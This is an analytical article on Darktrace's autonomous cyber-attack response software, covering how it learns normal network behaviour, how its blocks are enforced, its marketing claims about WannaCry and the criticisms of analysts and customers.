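# Darktrace's case for autonomous cyber response and its critics

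## What Darktrace's autonomous response does

Autonomous response is security software that interrupts a suspected cyber-attack on its own instead of alerting a person and waiting. It may cut one connection, restrict a computer to its normal activity or take the computer off the network. People review the decision afterwards. Darktrace, a British security company, put such a product on general sale in 2017. The company first called it Antigena, then RESPOND, and now calls it Autonomous Response.

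Mathematicians from the University of Cambridge and government intelligence specialists from Britain and the United States founded Darktrace in Cambridge in 2013. The company grew out of Invoke Capital, the investment firm of Mike Lynch, who had earlier run the software company Autonomy. Its first customer was the electricity generator Drax, according to *Darktrace, an immune system for computers*, a 2019 profile in the engineering magazine Ingenia. Darktrace (2026) counted nearly 10,000 customers by August 2026. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo has owned it since October 2024.

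### From traffic to alert

Older security tools mostly compare files and traffic with a list of signatures from threats analysts have seen before, so they miss new malware that matches nothing on the list. Darktrace's software, marketed as Self-Learning AI, builds a statistical model of each customer's normal activity and looks for departures from it. The learning is unsupervised, meaning nobody supplies examples labelled as attacks.

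*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a five-day ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer. Max Heinemeyer works for Darktrace, so this is the vendor's account. The case is still useful because the customer had set Antigena to propose actions and wait for approval, which nobody gave. The attack therefore ran to its end, leaving a record of what the software would have done at the time.

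The software first needs access to the network's traffic. In a common arrangement, the customer sets a central network switch to copy its traffic to a Darktrace appliance, as one engineer reports in PeerSpot's *Darktrace* (2026), a collection of customer reviews. Darktrace says the software inspects each packet and extracts facts such as the ports at either end, the protocol, and the version of SMB, which Windows computers use to share files. From these it computes whether a device is reading and writing in suspicious proportions, whether it normally connects to this destination, whether its traffic resembles a scan of the network, and whether it calls out repeatedly, as planted malware does when reporting to its controller.

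Over time these measurements form what Darktrace calls a pattern of life, the learned normal behaviour of a device, a user or a group of similar devices. Estimates of how long this takes vary. Dave Palmer, then Darktrace's director of technology, told the magazine WIRED that customers should not even look at the system for the first week. In WIRED's *Darktrace's AI is now automatically responding to hacks*, he said it reaches 80 per cent of its "intelligence" after a month and peaks at a year, though the article does not define the term. Customers' own estimates on PeerSpot range from a week or two to six months.

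In Heinemeyer's case, the first departure from the pattern came when one device downloaded an executable file from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted. The software scores such events, and Ingenia describes the score as the percentage likelihood that the threat is genuine. That description probably overstates what the score measures, because the software can only observe how unusual an event is, and unusual events are often innocent. The PeerSpot engineer recalled an alert about a developer copying files to a cloud service for the first time, which turned out to be legitimate work.

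Darktrace's product also contains detection models, which are sets of conditions, and a score alone does not trigger a response. Activity that meets a model's conditions raises a model breach. The conditions can require several anomalies together. *Threat Discovery*, a Darktrace case sheet, shows a response model firing only after multiple anomalies had built up. The company's early slogan of "no rules, no signatures" is a little misleading, because the models are rules of a sort, though they refer to measures of abnormality rather than signatures of known malware.

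After a breach, the software chooses an action based on the event, its wider context and any limits the customer has set. Darktrace's stated principle is to take the least aggressive step that will contain the threat. Darktrace says that on the automatic setting, suspicious file-sharing on port 445 may lead the software to block only that port.

### The range of responses

Darktrace attaches no single fixed duration to each action. Its documents and published cases give the following picture, from mildest to harshest:

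- Block matching connections. The software stops one connection and any later one that fits the same description, such as all outgoing traffic to port 21, which file transfers use. Examples from Darktrace last one hour and three hours.
- Enforce the group's pattern of life. The device may do only what it or its peers normally do.
- Enforce the device's own pattern of life. This is stricter, because the habits of the peers no longer count. In Darktrace's *Auto-Color Backdoor*, an account of an attack on a Linux machine, a pattern-of-life restriction ran for 30 minutes.
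- Block all outgoing or all incoming traffic. A 2017 case in Darktrace's *Every rule has an exception* involved a ten-minute block on everything leaving one device.
- Quarantine the device, which stops traffic in both directions. When staff start a quarantine from Cisco's security console, it expires after two days by default, according to Cisco's *Darktrace /NETWORK*.

A security administrator at the mining company Tharisa told PeerSpot that if more than 2.5 gigabytes of data leave within a few minutes, the software blocks for an hour, raises an alert, and keeps extending the block until the device is fully isolated. Staff can also start an action by hand, choosing the device, the type of action and the duration, according to Swimlane's integration manual, *Darktrace*. Short blocks limit the harm from a mistake, but they only delay a real attack, because none of these network actions removes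 malware from an infected machine.

Antigena proposed responses from most of this range during the attack Heinemeyer describes. At the initial download, it proposed blocking connections to the one rare server and port. When the device contacted the server again, Antigena proposed blocking all outgoing traffic. The device then made over 160,000 failed connections inside the network, apparently looking for other machines to attack, and was inactive for four days. When it became active again, it sent a remote administration tool to 38 other devices and compromised 28 of them. At 08:03 Antigena proposed restricting the device to its pattern of life, and at 08:43 it proposed blocking all the device's outgoing traffic. The ransomware eventually encrypted files from at least 40 devices, and Antigena then proposed full quarantine.

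Antigena proposed blocking all outgoing traffic early in the attack but started again with a milder step days later, which suggests that it assesses each new burst of activity afresh. Heinemeyer concludes that the first block would have stopped the attack. The record shows that the software noticed the attack early and chose sensible actions, but not what the attackers would have tried next if that first server had become unreachable.

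The actions differ outside the office network because cloud and email services have their own controls. In a 2018 white paper, Darktrace lists shutting down a virtual machine, changing the permissions on stored files, ending a user's sessions, temporarily disabling an account, and holding back emails that resemble one that has already infected someone. The company is more cautious around industrial equipment. It typically places the product at the border between the control systems and the office network, citing safety.

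### How a block reaches the network

An appliance that receives only a copy of the traffic cannot block packets directly, so Darktrace usually uses TCP resets instead. TCP is the protocol behind most file-sharing, remote-login and web traffic. It keeps a connection open between two computers until one of them ends it, and a reset packet ends it immediately. The appliance sends each computer a forged reset that appears to come from the other. TaoSecurity's *Benefits of Short Term Incident Containment* (2004), a blog post by an incident-response consultant, described this method nine years before Darktrace existed, so the company's contribution is in deciding when to use it.

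A reset ends only one connection, so to maintain a block for an hour, the appliance has to keep monitoring traffic and reset each new attempt.

The reset also has to arrive in time. Computers number the data they exchange over TCP, and the receiver ignores a reset whose number falls outside the range it currently expects. On a fast link that range moves quickly, and a short exchange may be over before the reset arrives. Vectra's *TCP reset does not stop modern attacks* emphasizes this problem, but Vectra has a commercial interest in the criticism because it sells a rival product that does not use resets. Vectra also claims too broadly that encryption prevents forged resets. This is true inside a VPN tunnel but not for an ordinary encrypted web connection, where the TCP header is not encrypted. ExtraHop, another rival with the same interest, accepts that resets can work but warns that network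 switches may mistake them for a flood attack and drop them.

Stellar Cyber's manual is better evidence on placement, because the company's own sensors send resets. Its *ATH Example* page warns that firewalls and proxies along the route may discard these packets, and that the method fails if a device in between rewrites the original source address. So the sensor must sit where it can see both sides of a conversation and where its forged packets can reach both computers.

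Resets cannot stop traffic sent over UDP, the other main protocol for carrying internet traffic, because UDP sends packets without first opening a connection. Most lookups of internet names use UDP, and attackers can hide outgoing data in those lookups, a risk Darktrace raised in the Auto-Color case. An old post on Cisco Community, a user forum, also says that resets work only on TCP and recommends changing the blocking rules on a router or firewall instead.

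Malebo Lethoba, a security analyst at a large healthcare company that used Darktrace, wrote on PeerSpot that autonomous response "doesn't work" in a shared data centre. The product relied on sending forged resets through a core switch, and a tenant in such a building may have no switching layer of its own. The complaint did not extend to detection, which the same review rated among Darktrace's most valuable functions.

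Darktrace generally handles such gaps by passing the block to a firewall, which sits in the path of the traffic and can refuse a packet whatever the protocol. Darktrace advertises its integration with Cisco firewalls as reaching "more network areas, including UDP connections", and so comes close to conceding that resets alone leave holes. But a firewall can stop only traffic that passes through it, and another PeerSpot reviewer valued Darktrace because traditional firewalls had missed traffic between machines on the same subnet. The integration would therefore help Lethoba's company with data leaving the building, provided it controls a suitable firewall there, but probably much less with malware moving between neighbouring machines.

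### Who approves an action

Darktrace offers two modes. In human confirmation mode, the software proposes an action and a member of the security team must approve it in Darktrace's console or on a phone. In autonomous mode, which older documents call active mode, the software acts at once and people review its actions afterwards. WIRED reported that the approval step came out of the early trials and that some companies were unwilling to let a machine make the decision.

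The choice of mode matters most when nobody is at work. Darktrace's *To Be XOR Not to Be* describes an infection at a customer that used human confirmation mode. The alerts probably came before staff were online in the morning, and staff isolated the device by hand a few hours after the initial breach.

According to Darktrace's 2018 white paper, a customer can apply either mode to the whole organisation or to a single device, system or group of users. It can also restrict the software to certain hours, devices or types of event. A firm could, for instance, let it act alone on laptops overnight but require approval for anything that touches the payroll server. The event types include external attacks, insider threats and "compliance". Compliance events need not involve an attack. The software can block Google Drive or the anonymising network Tor simply because company policy forbids them.

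Many customers move to fully autonomous operation "within weeks", Darktrace says, without giving a number.

### Names and dates

Darktrace announced Antigena on 1 March 2016, with three modules covering internet access, messages and network connections. Darktrace (2016) also promised "no false alerts", but no detector of unusual behaviour can avoid them entirely. Selected companies then tried the product, and general sale began in early April 2017, when SiliconANGLE's *Security startup Darktrace introduces ‘digital antibody’ against malware* (2017) covered the launch. Some accounts, including Ingenia's, date the launch to 2016. WannaCry, a worm (malware that spreads between machines without anyone clicking on anything), appeared about five weeks after general sale began.

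Antigena Version 2 added an email module, response in cloud services, and links to firewalls and switches. Darktrace released it alongside the 2018 white paper, though the company dates the launch of its email product to 2019. A version for laptops and other endpoints followed, and by April 2022 Darktrace (2022) said it offered response across email, cloud, endpoint and network.

Darktrace then renamed Antigena RESPOND and called the detection side DETECT. Swimlane's manual, which has examples from 2024, still lists a command called "Antigena Manual" for starting RESPOND actions. Darktrace later folded both products into its ActiveAI Security Platform and went back to the generic term "autonomous response", so its *Autonomous Response Overview* is a data sheet about RESPOND.

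On 3 August 2026 Darktrace renamed its products again, calling the platform the Behavioral Defense Platform and the underlying technology Adaptive AI. It describes Adaptive AI as a mixture of anomaly detection, probabilistic reasoning, graph analysis and large language models. The platform now monitors customers' AI agents as well as their staff and machines. Its basic sequence of learning normal behaviour, detecting a deviation and responding is the same one Darktrace was selling in 2017.

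On 13 November 2026, Darktrace announced that it had opened its platform to customers' own AI assistants, which changes who can approve some response actions. The assistants can retrieve model alerts, formerly called model breaches, and in the product that monitors AI systems they can confirm, extend or cancel a response action. Darktrace advises customers to keep human oversight of anything disruptive. If a customer ignores this advice, one piece of software could propose an action and another could approve it.

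## Darktrace's argument that human approval comes too late

Darktrace wants customers to let its software act without human approval because it thinks that approval will often come after the damage is done. The company set out the argument most fully in its 2018 white paper and was still repeating it, with newer examples, in November 2026.

### The premises

Some attacks move faster than staff can react. The white paper's main example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Darktrace says ransomware can infect dozens of computers within a few minutes, and that Darktrace's software can detect and contain an outbreak in about two seconds. Staff are slower partly because they must sort through a large number of alerts each day, and Darktrace argues that hiring more staff would not make the response fast enough.

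Many attacks also come when nobody is at work. Darktrace (2022) cites research by the security firm Mandiant, which found that over half of ransomware compromises happened outside working hours.

Older automation can act at any hour, but it follows rules written in advance. Darktrace says such rules miss new attacks and usually allow only a blanket block or quarantine. The company now makes the same argument about attacks by AI agents. Darktrace's *When AI Agents Attack* (2026) discusses a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute on agents that devised new chains of attack by themselves.

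The last premise is that a narrow block should do little harm if the software is wrong. In the white paper's example, an infected device starts connecting to a server in Portugal, and Antigena blocks only that connection. When the malware switches to another route, Antigena restricts the device to activity that is normal for its peers, and later to activity that is normal for the device itself. Darktrace says the user could keep using normal applications and file shares without noticing.

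Darktrace concludes that the software should act first, giving people time to investigate and repair the damage. It does not propose replacing security staff.

Darktrace tends to conflate two different problems: people are slow to approve actions, and sometimes no one is on duty. Hiring more staff would not let a person approve a block within two seconds. Gaps in night cover are easier to fix, since a company can pay for a night shift or an outside monitoring service. Darktrace also advertises a phone app that lets staff contain threats "within seconds" when they are between shifts or out of the office. If the app worked that well in practice, approval would often come in time.

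### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry should be the best case for this argument, because it spread from machine to machine on its own. It struck on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending. English hospital trusts began reporting problems late that morning, and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm. That evening a security researcher activated a kill-switch, which stopped the malware from locking more devices. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of England's 236 trusts.

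Another 46 trusts avoided infection but still suffered disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. This supports Darktrace's case for narrow blocks, because people who lacked timely information probably shut down more than they needed to.

Darktrace has given several accounts of what its software did that day. On 15 May, Darktrace (2017) announced that a number of customers, including an unnamed NHS agency, had detected and contained WannaCry. Darktrace said the software spotted the worm "within minutes" and alerted customers as the worm tried to spread, and that the infection ended before it did any damage. The company credited its AI technology and described in general what Antigena can do, but did not say that Antigena had blocked anything.

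In *Darktrace's Response Against WannaCry Ransomware*, Tsonchev (2017), a Darktrace employee, gave an account of one client the next day. Infected devices were scanning the client's network and random internet addresses for machines with file-sharing open. The software took one second to notice many of these devices. That is compatible with "within minutes", because the anomaly scores rose as the scanning continued, and only high scores alerted the customer. Tsonchev described Antigena only in general terms and reported no block. The worm was active on several of the client's devices, so apparently nothing had stopped it at the first one.

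By 31 July 2018, Darktrace (2018) had expanded its claim, saying that Antigena had "successfully interrupted the attack across the NHS". This cannot be literally true. Two days later, Digital Health's *NHS trusts sign up to Darktrace threat-hunting software* (2018) reported that only nine NHS organisations had installed Darktrace's technology. The Milton Keynes hospital trust, one of the four customers named in the July release, had already said that it chose Darktrace after WannaCry.

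John Dyer, a senior account director at Darktrace, told a London conference that customers running the company's autonomous features had stopped the WannaCry worm within two seconds of its entering their networks (Computing, *'We stopped WannaCry outbreak within two seconds,' says Darktrace's John Dyer*). He spoke after June 2017, since he also discussed NotPetya, a destructive worm that appeared that month.

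Neither Dyer nor the July release names a customer whose network Antigena protected from WannaCry. The National Audit Office does not mention Darktrace, but this is only weak evidence against the company, because the office's investigators interviewed national bodies and visited four trusts, and could easily have missed one agency that came to no harm. Press coverage adds little. Information Age's *NHS Trust successfully fought back WannaCry ransomware with AI* (2017) repeats the May release almost word for word, but changes the "agency" to a trust.

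The closest thing to corroboration comes from Cyberseer, a security firm that runs Darktrace's software for its own customers and so has an interest in praising it. Cyberseer reported that its analysts had used Darktrace to find WannaCry at several customers, including a large insurance group, and that the worm had been "stopped at the early stages". It said its analysts advised customers on how to respond, and it did not mention Antigena.

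Darktrace was explicit when Antigena acted against a ransomware attack on a British construction company. In September 2017, it said the software had "instantly generated an autonomous response", blocking the suspect connections and enforcing the device's pattern of life (Darktrace, 2017). The vaguer wording in May suggests that at the NHS agency the software raised the alarm and people contained the worm. Antigena had been on general sale for only five weeks by then, so few customers can have been running it in autonomous mode. It may still have stopped the worm at some of them, as Dyer said.

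WannaCry supports the premise about speed better than the premise about new attacks. In its May release, Darktrace called the malware "never-seen-before" and said that tools based on rules and signatures had fallen short. But Microsoft had issued a patch for the underlying flaw in March 2017, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts on 17 March and 28 April to apply it. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and that properly managed firewalls would have protected them anyway.

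Dyer said that a manufacturer running Darktrace's software succumbed to NotPetya because it had not yet turned on the autonomous features. The story fits the argument well, since an alert alone does not stop a fast worm. But Dyer did not name the manufacturer or give any times, so outsiders cannot check how long its staff had to react or whether resets would have worked on its network.

### Slower attacks

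Many of the ransomware attacks Darktrace has described were much slower than WannaCry. Its 2021 paper *How ransomware unfolds with and without Autonomous Response* covers four attacks on organisations that were trialling Darktrace's software without full autonomous response. At a Canadian energy company, encryption began just over 12 hours after the attacker started exploring the network. An attack on a retailer took two weeks. An earlier sales paper, *Ransomware*, describes an attack in which four hours passed between a malware download and the first encrypted file. The attackers then encrypted over 200,000 files in 12 hours. The attack that Heinemeyer described lasted five days.

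A person paying attention could have approved a block in any of these cases. At the retailer, Darktrace's software produced 15 incident reports, but nobody was monitoring it during the trial. Staff at an American agricultural organisation reacted to the alerts and stopped an attack there before it did serious damage. Darktrace reasonably calls reliance on such reactions "a dangerous game", but the danger it describes is mostly that nobody will be paying attention.

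The case for speed is much stronger once encryption starts. The 2021 paper also describes a device that began encrypting shared files with previously unknown ransomware. Antigena was in autonomous mode and blocked the device's unusual connections one second after detection, after the malware had encrypted four files. It then quarantined the device for 24 hours. In the earlier paper's example, an employee of a telecommunications company opened personal email on a work phone and downloaded ransomware after the security team had left for the weekend. The software raised an alert within nine seconds and acted a few seconds later. No approval process could have been as fast in either case. Autonomous mode therefore seems most valuable as a last line of defence, after people have missed the earlier warnings.

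### Human confirmation as a first stage

Darktrace nevertheless recommends starting with human confirmation mode. Heinemeyer calls it a "starter mode", and the white paper recommends it so that customers can build confidence in the software's decisions before switching to autonomous mode. Staff can compare the software's proposals with their own judgement and reject bad ones before they do any harm. This is a limited test, though, because a few weeks may not include a serious attack. During that time the customer also remains exposed to the delay that Darktrace warns about.

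The early-morning infection mentioned above, at a customer using human confirmation mode, shows the delay by the clock. It began on 15 August 2022, and the malware was XorDDoS, which takes over Linux machines and uses them to flood other targets with traffic. Darktrace published these times, in the customer's time zone:

- Midnight: after days of failed attempts from various addresses, an outsider logs in to an internet-facing device. The connection lasts about an hour and a half, and the outsider uploads around 3.3 megabytes.
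- 6:07: the device downloads a ZIP file from an Iraqi site that the network has almost never contacted.
- 6:36: the software proposes blocking all the device's outgoing connections for an hour. Nobody approves it.
- 6:59: the device downloads two programs disguised as text files, probably XorDDoS itself.
- 7:01 to 7:04: detection models flag repeated attempts to reach the malware's control servers. The customer's firewall appears to have blocked these attempts.
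- 8:54: staff quarantine the device by hand.

Darktrace claims that autonomous mode would have "entirely prevented" the infection. The proposed block probably would have prevented the downloads at 6:59, since the device fetched those files through an outgoing connection. But by the time the system proposed the block, the attacker had had access for more than six hours and had already put 3.3 megabytes of data on the device. Darktrace does not say what the data contained. A block on outgoing connections might also have left the incoming login route open, and the attacker could then have delivered the malware through it.

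The block may also have been too short. Darktrace says the hour would have given the security team time to get back online, but by its own timeline the block would have expired at 7:36, 78 minutes before staff acted at 8:54. The software might well have imposed a new block when the device next misbehaved, as it is designed to do, but prevention was not certain.

The software was also slow by the white paper's standard, proposing the block 29 minutes after the ZIP download. Darktrace called the model that fired "Antigena File then New Outbound Block", which suggests that it required a suspicious file followed by a new outgoing connection. After that proposal, a person on call would have had 23 minutes to approve the block before the malware arrived. This customer needed either somebody awake to approve the block or software with permission to act, but not a two-second response.

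### A case in which the software acted

In April 2025 an attacker broke into a server at an American chemicals company through a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform. The attacker eventually installed a backdoor called Auto-Color, which gives the case its name. In the early hours of 27 April the server downloaded a ZIP file and then looked up an internet address of a kind attackers use to test for weaknesses or smuggle out data. Darktrace reports that its software quickly restricted the server to its normal behaviour, or "pattern of life", for 30 minutes.

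The attack continued anyway. The server received more malicious requests and downloaded seven files in total. About ten hours later it fetched and ran a script, then connected to an address associated with a platform for controlling hacked machines. Around 24 hours after the break-in, the attacker downloaded the Auto-Color malware itself. Darktrace does not explain why the software's actions failed to prevent this.

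The malware's arrival triggered an alert at Darktrace's operations centre, where human analysts investigated and extended the existing restrictions by 24 hours. Auto-Color then tried for six hours to reach its control server, and the software blocked the attempts. This mattered because Auto-Color stays largely dormant until it makes contact. Darktrace rightly credits its analysts as well as its software, since the automatic restriction was fast but brief and people chose to extend it. The case supports letting software act first, but it also shows how much can depend on someone checking the alert soon afterwards.

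### Darktrace's choice of evidence

Darktrace selected all these cases and wrote most of the accounts. The cases are good evidence that the software can notice real attacks and sometimes interrupt them within seconds. When the company publishes exact times, as it did for XorDDoS, readers can check its conclusions. But the cases cannot show how often the software misses an attack or blocks legitimate work, because a vendor has little reason to publish such failures. Claims about what Antigena "would have" done have a further weakness, because they assume that a blocked attacker would not have tried something else.

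The 2021 paper describes an attack on a Canadian defence contractor that had Antigena active on only a few devices. The attacker's ransomware encrypted unprotected devices on the same network but did not harm the protected ones. This comparison is better evidence than a hypothetical block, although Darktrace does not say how many devices were in each group or how the contractor chose them.

In May 2018, a year after WannaCry, Darktrace (2018) said that Antigena was defending over 200 organisations, responding within two seconds to the earliest signs of a threat, blocking seven threats every minute and saving each security analyst an average of ten hours a week. Seven a minute is about 10,000 a day, or roughly 50 a day for each of 200 organisations. Each customer is unlikely to have faced 50 serious attacks a day, so the total probably includes minor events, repeated blocks on the same device,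 breaches of company policy and some mistakes. Without a breakdown, the total does not show how much harm Antigena prevented.

The two-second figure measures the delay between recognising a sign of trouble and responding to it. It does not include the time the software takes to recognise the sign, which was most of half an hour in the XorDDoS case.

### Human oversight of AI assistants

On 13 November 2026, Darktrace advised customers to keep human oversight of disruptive actions by their AI assistants, which seems to be in tension with its argument for speed. The company also offers a read-only connection, and in one of its examples an assistant suggests a response to each alert and a human analyst decides. Six days later, in a post welcoming a new Microsoft security product, Darktrace called autonomous detection and response "now a requirement". It wrote that people should set the objectives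 and limits, and that autonomous systems should do the work within them.

The two positions can be reconciled because the actions involved carry different risks. Through the new connection, an assistant can mark a website as trusted or release an email that Darktrace's software has held back. Waiting ten minutes for a person to approve such a step usually does little harm, while a wrong decision could let an attacker in. A brief block on one suspicious network connection should do little harm even if it is a mistake, but delaying it may do serious damage.

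But the November advice depends on how disruptive an action is, and some of Darktrace's own responses are very disruptive. A full quarantine of a hospital server could stop essential work whether an outside assistant or Darktrace's software ordered it. Applied consistently, the advice would favour autonomous mode for short, narrow blocks and human approval for the most disruptive measures, except perhaps during an outbreak as fast as WannaCry. Customers can already come close to this by requiring approval for particular devices. Darktrace makes no exception for the most disruptive measures in its general case for autonomous mode, because it assumes that the software's response will always be proportionate.

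## What analysts and customers dispute about the product

Darktrace's case for letting its software act without approval depends on the software making few mistakes or ones that do little harm. Rival vendors doubt that the mistakes are rare. According to The Stack, a technology news site, they say the system "only finds what is different, not malicious".

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

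Darktrace's rivals have products to sell, but satisfied customers also report alerts about harmless activity. In G2's *Darktrace / NETWORK Reviews*, a reviewer in education recalls a strange login that turned out to be an IT worker using a different computer, and still gives the product five stars. The engineer on PeerSpot whose alert concerned a developer's innocent upload rates the software nine out of ten, though he says it never found an unusual attack while he was at the company, only abnormal activity by staff.

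Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The software flags 99 per cent of the malicious events and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It then raises about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are right. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Darktrace.)

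People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a harsher example, a small office with 100,000 events a day and only two intrusions. With the same 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, a detector that caught both intrusions would be right about 2 per cent of the time. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, it could flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. Catching more intrusions matters much less, since at that lower false alarm rate a detector that catches only 70 per cent of them still has 58 per cent of its alarms right.

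Axelsson found that the anomaly detectors of the time produced far too many false alarms to meet this standard. He had only one suitable study to draw on, from 1993, so his result is weak evidence about current products, though the arithmetic still applies to them.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued more broadly in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding attacks unlike any seen before. Errors also do more harm in security than in product recommendations, where a bad suggestion does a shop almost no harm. And when a system reports abnormal activity, the operator still has to work out what the activity means. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) still described machine learning for intrusion detection as an area with research opportunities.

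Axelsson's argument has a reasonable technical reply. He assumed that each intrusion affects a single event, but accepted that an intruder using a stolen identity would probably leave more traces. Requiring several anomalies together, as some of Darktrace's models do, also reduces false alarms. If two signals were independent and each appeared in 1 per cent of harmless events, both would appear in only 0.01 per cent.

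Innocent anomalies are often related, though. A developer's first upload to a cloud service may involve both a new destination and an unusually large transfer. Waiting for a second signal also takes time, which probably explains much of the half-hour delay in the XorDDoS case. Acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the system useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long a defender should wait before responding.

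Darktrace's answer to the volume of alerts is Cyber AI Analyst, which it introduced in late 2019 to investigate threats automatically, according to the news site Verdict. A system administrator on G2 says it does the work of several human analysts in a fraction of the time. That probably makes a large number of alerts manageable. It is less clear that the tool helps with wrongful blocks, because a response that comes within seconds may leave no time to investigate first.

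False alarms are a problem for human approval too. Axelsson thought a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. He cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. An analyst who receives 100 bad proposals a day might start approving everything or nothing, which would leave the customer with the delay of human approval but not much of the protection.

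### When acting at once still pays

Software that is usually wrong can still be worth running in autonomous mode, if a correct block saves much more than a wrongful one costs. Let p be the share of alarms that are right, L the average loss that a correct block averts, and C the average cost of a wrongful block. Acting on every alarm pays when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. In the example above there are about ten false alarms for every true one, so L must be more than about ten times C. The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate:

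| Share of harmless events flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 101 × C |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 10 × C |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% | 1 × C |
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% | 0.1 × C |

If each wrongful one-hour block wastes £50 of an employee's time, the false alarms cost £5,000 a day at the 0.1 per cent rate. Each correct block then has to prevent a little over £500 in losses on average to offset them, which is easy to achieve if some of the blocks stop ransomware. But if each wrongful block interrupts a payment system and costs £20,000, each correct one has to prevent more than £200,000 in losses.

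L is also smaller than it first appears. If the alternative is human approval, L includes only the damage an attack does while the software waits for a person. A ten-minute wait would have mattered little in the two-week attack on a retailer, but a lot once encryption had started.

Many correct blocks also prevent no loss, because the attack would have failed anyway. ForAllSecure's *Why I'm not sold on machine learning in autonomous security*, a security vendor's blog post, distinguishes attacks from intrusions, which are attacks that succeed. Network scans and guesses at default passwords usually fail even if nobody blocks them. If nine of the ten malicious events in the example would have failed on their own, stopping the tenth would have to save about 100 times the cost of a wrongful block.

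Darktrace's best reply is that a mistaken block does little harm because its blocks are narrow. *The tech driving Arrow McLaren SP to the top*, an article on Darktrace's website about a racing team that uses its software, describes Antigena as taking "precise action". If the blocks are that precise, fairly frequent mistakes would be tolerable.

This works less well when the legitimate activity continues. At Tharisa, the mining company whose blocks escalate to full isolation, a new cloud backup that kept trying to upload could trigger the whole sequence. Customers can exclude known activity, and Lethoba, the healthcare analyst who criticised the product's reliance on resets, told PeerSpot that this is easy. But an attacker could then hide in the excluded activity. Axelsson noted that an attacker may also be able to teach an anomaly detection system that his activity is normal.

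Even a narrow response can block a machine that did nothing unusual. A support engineer on G2 says automatic blocking "usually gets it right", but that the software sometimes misidentifies devices when their network addresses change, so a device "gets tied to the wrong activity".

### Peel Hunt's note

In October 2021 the London broker Peel Hunt advised investors to sell Darktrace's shares. Its analysts had talked to customers and reported that many felt there was "a gap between the promise and reality", according to Verdict. Many also considered the product "more of a glorified rule/pattern-based system", as quoted by The Stack. Peel Hunt ranked Darktrace's research spending third lowest among 26 peers and set a target price of 473p. The shares fell 24 per cent, from a high of 965p on the Friday to 728p early the next week.

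Peel Hunt's price target was about half Friday's share price but nearly double the 250p at which Darktrace had floated six months earlier. Peel Hunt thought investors were paying too much for the company, but it expected strong growth to continue and did not say the product was worthless.

The phrase about rules is partly fair, and some customers describe the detection models in similar terms. A reviewer at a gambling company complained on G2 that the preconfigured "rules" needed better filtering to prevent false positives. Another, in financial services, tested the product by scanning the network for machines over UDP. The self-learning software "did not detect my blatant actions", the reviewer wrote, and Darktrace responded by creating a custom model for UDP traffic.

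Still, these rules draw on learned behaviour, so the complaint undermines Darktrace's early "no rules" slogan more than its method. It is also unclear how common the complaint was, because the published extracts from the note include the word "many" but no number.

Darktrace's spending is another concern. The Economist reported that Darktrace had spent 82 per cent of a year's revenue on sales and marketing and 6 per cent on research and development, according to The Stack. The short seller Quintessential later put marketing at about 100 per cent of revenue, in a report excerpted by Value Investors Club (2023). Darktrace's revenue was $93.1 million in the quarter to September 2021, so it spent roughly $5.6 million on research and development that quarter if the 6 per cent share still held.

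A small research budget makes it harder for a company to stay ahead of its competitors. Joel Stradling, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that Darktrace had been very innovative at first but that "the competition has closed the gap", Verdict reported. A small research budget does not prove that a product is bad, however, and a young company may need to spend heavily to find customers.

Peel Hunt also thought the product would be hard to defend in a budget review because it was expensive and did a bit of everything. A commenter on a forum for system administrators similarly said that customers still needed separate tools for monitoring the network and protecting endpoints. Customers who like the product often accept this. One on G2 recommends using it alongside a SIEM, a system that collects and searches security logs, and warns against using it as a replacement.

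Darktrace replied that Peel Hunt had looked only at its network product, and that its software also protects other parts of a customer's systems. It added that satisfaction among its 5,900 customers "remains industry-leading". As Verdict reported it, the reply did not address the complaint about rules.

In early 2022 Jack Stockdale, Darktrace's chief technology officer, told the newspaper City A.M. that the company had 6,500 clients. He also cited research by the bank Berenberg in which 65 per cent of customers said they would spend more on Darktrace's products. That finding suggests most customers did not feel cheated, but it is weaker evidence that the software works, because customers may never learn which attacks it missed. By then the broker Peel Hunt had raised its rating of the shares to "hold". City A.M. took this as a sign of confidence, but a broker may also upgrade a share because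 it has become cheaper.

### Customer reviews

Reviews are mostly favourable, and the 46 on G2 average 4.4 out of 5. Reviewers praise the automatic blocking and the view the software gives them of their networks. They complain about the price, the false positives and how hard the system is to learn. Several say the alerts are worst in the early months, while the software is still learning.

Some of the praise fits Darktrace's argument well. One reviewer has five support staff for 1,000 users and nearly 2,500 devices, including those high-school students bring onto campus. A team that small could hardly staff a night shift, and the reviewer values having a response at any hour. But the reviewer also says Antigena "can throw false positives from time to time".

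G2 also has a direct report of wrongful blocks. A reviewer in manufacturing likes that the software "cuts us off the moment something goes wrong", but says that "very rarely" it does so by mistake and IT has to bring people back online. The reviewer gives no figures for how often this happens or how long people wait, but gave the product five stars and evidently thinks the protection is worth the occasional interruption.

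Mistakes with email may be easier to correct. An information security specialist at the Arab Open University told PeerSpot that the software notifies people when it blocks a message and they can ask for a human to check the decision. He praised its handling of phishing but rated the product six out of ten.

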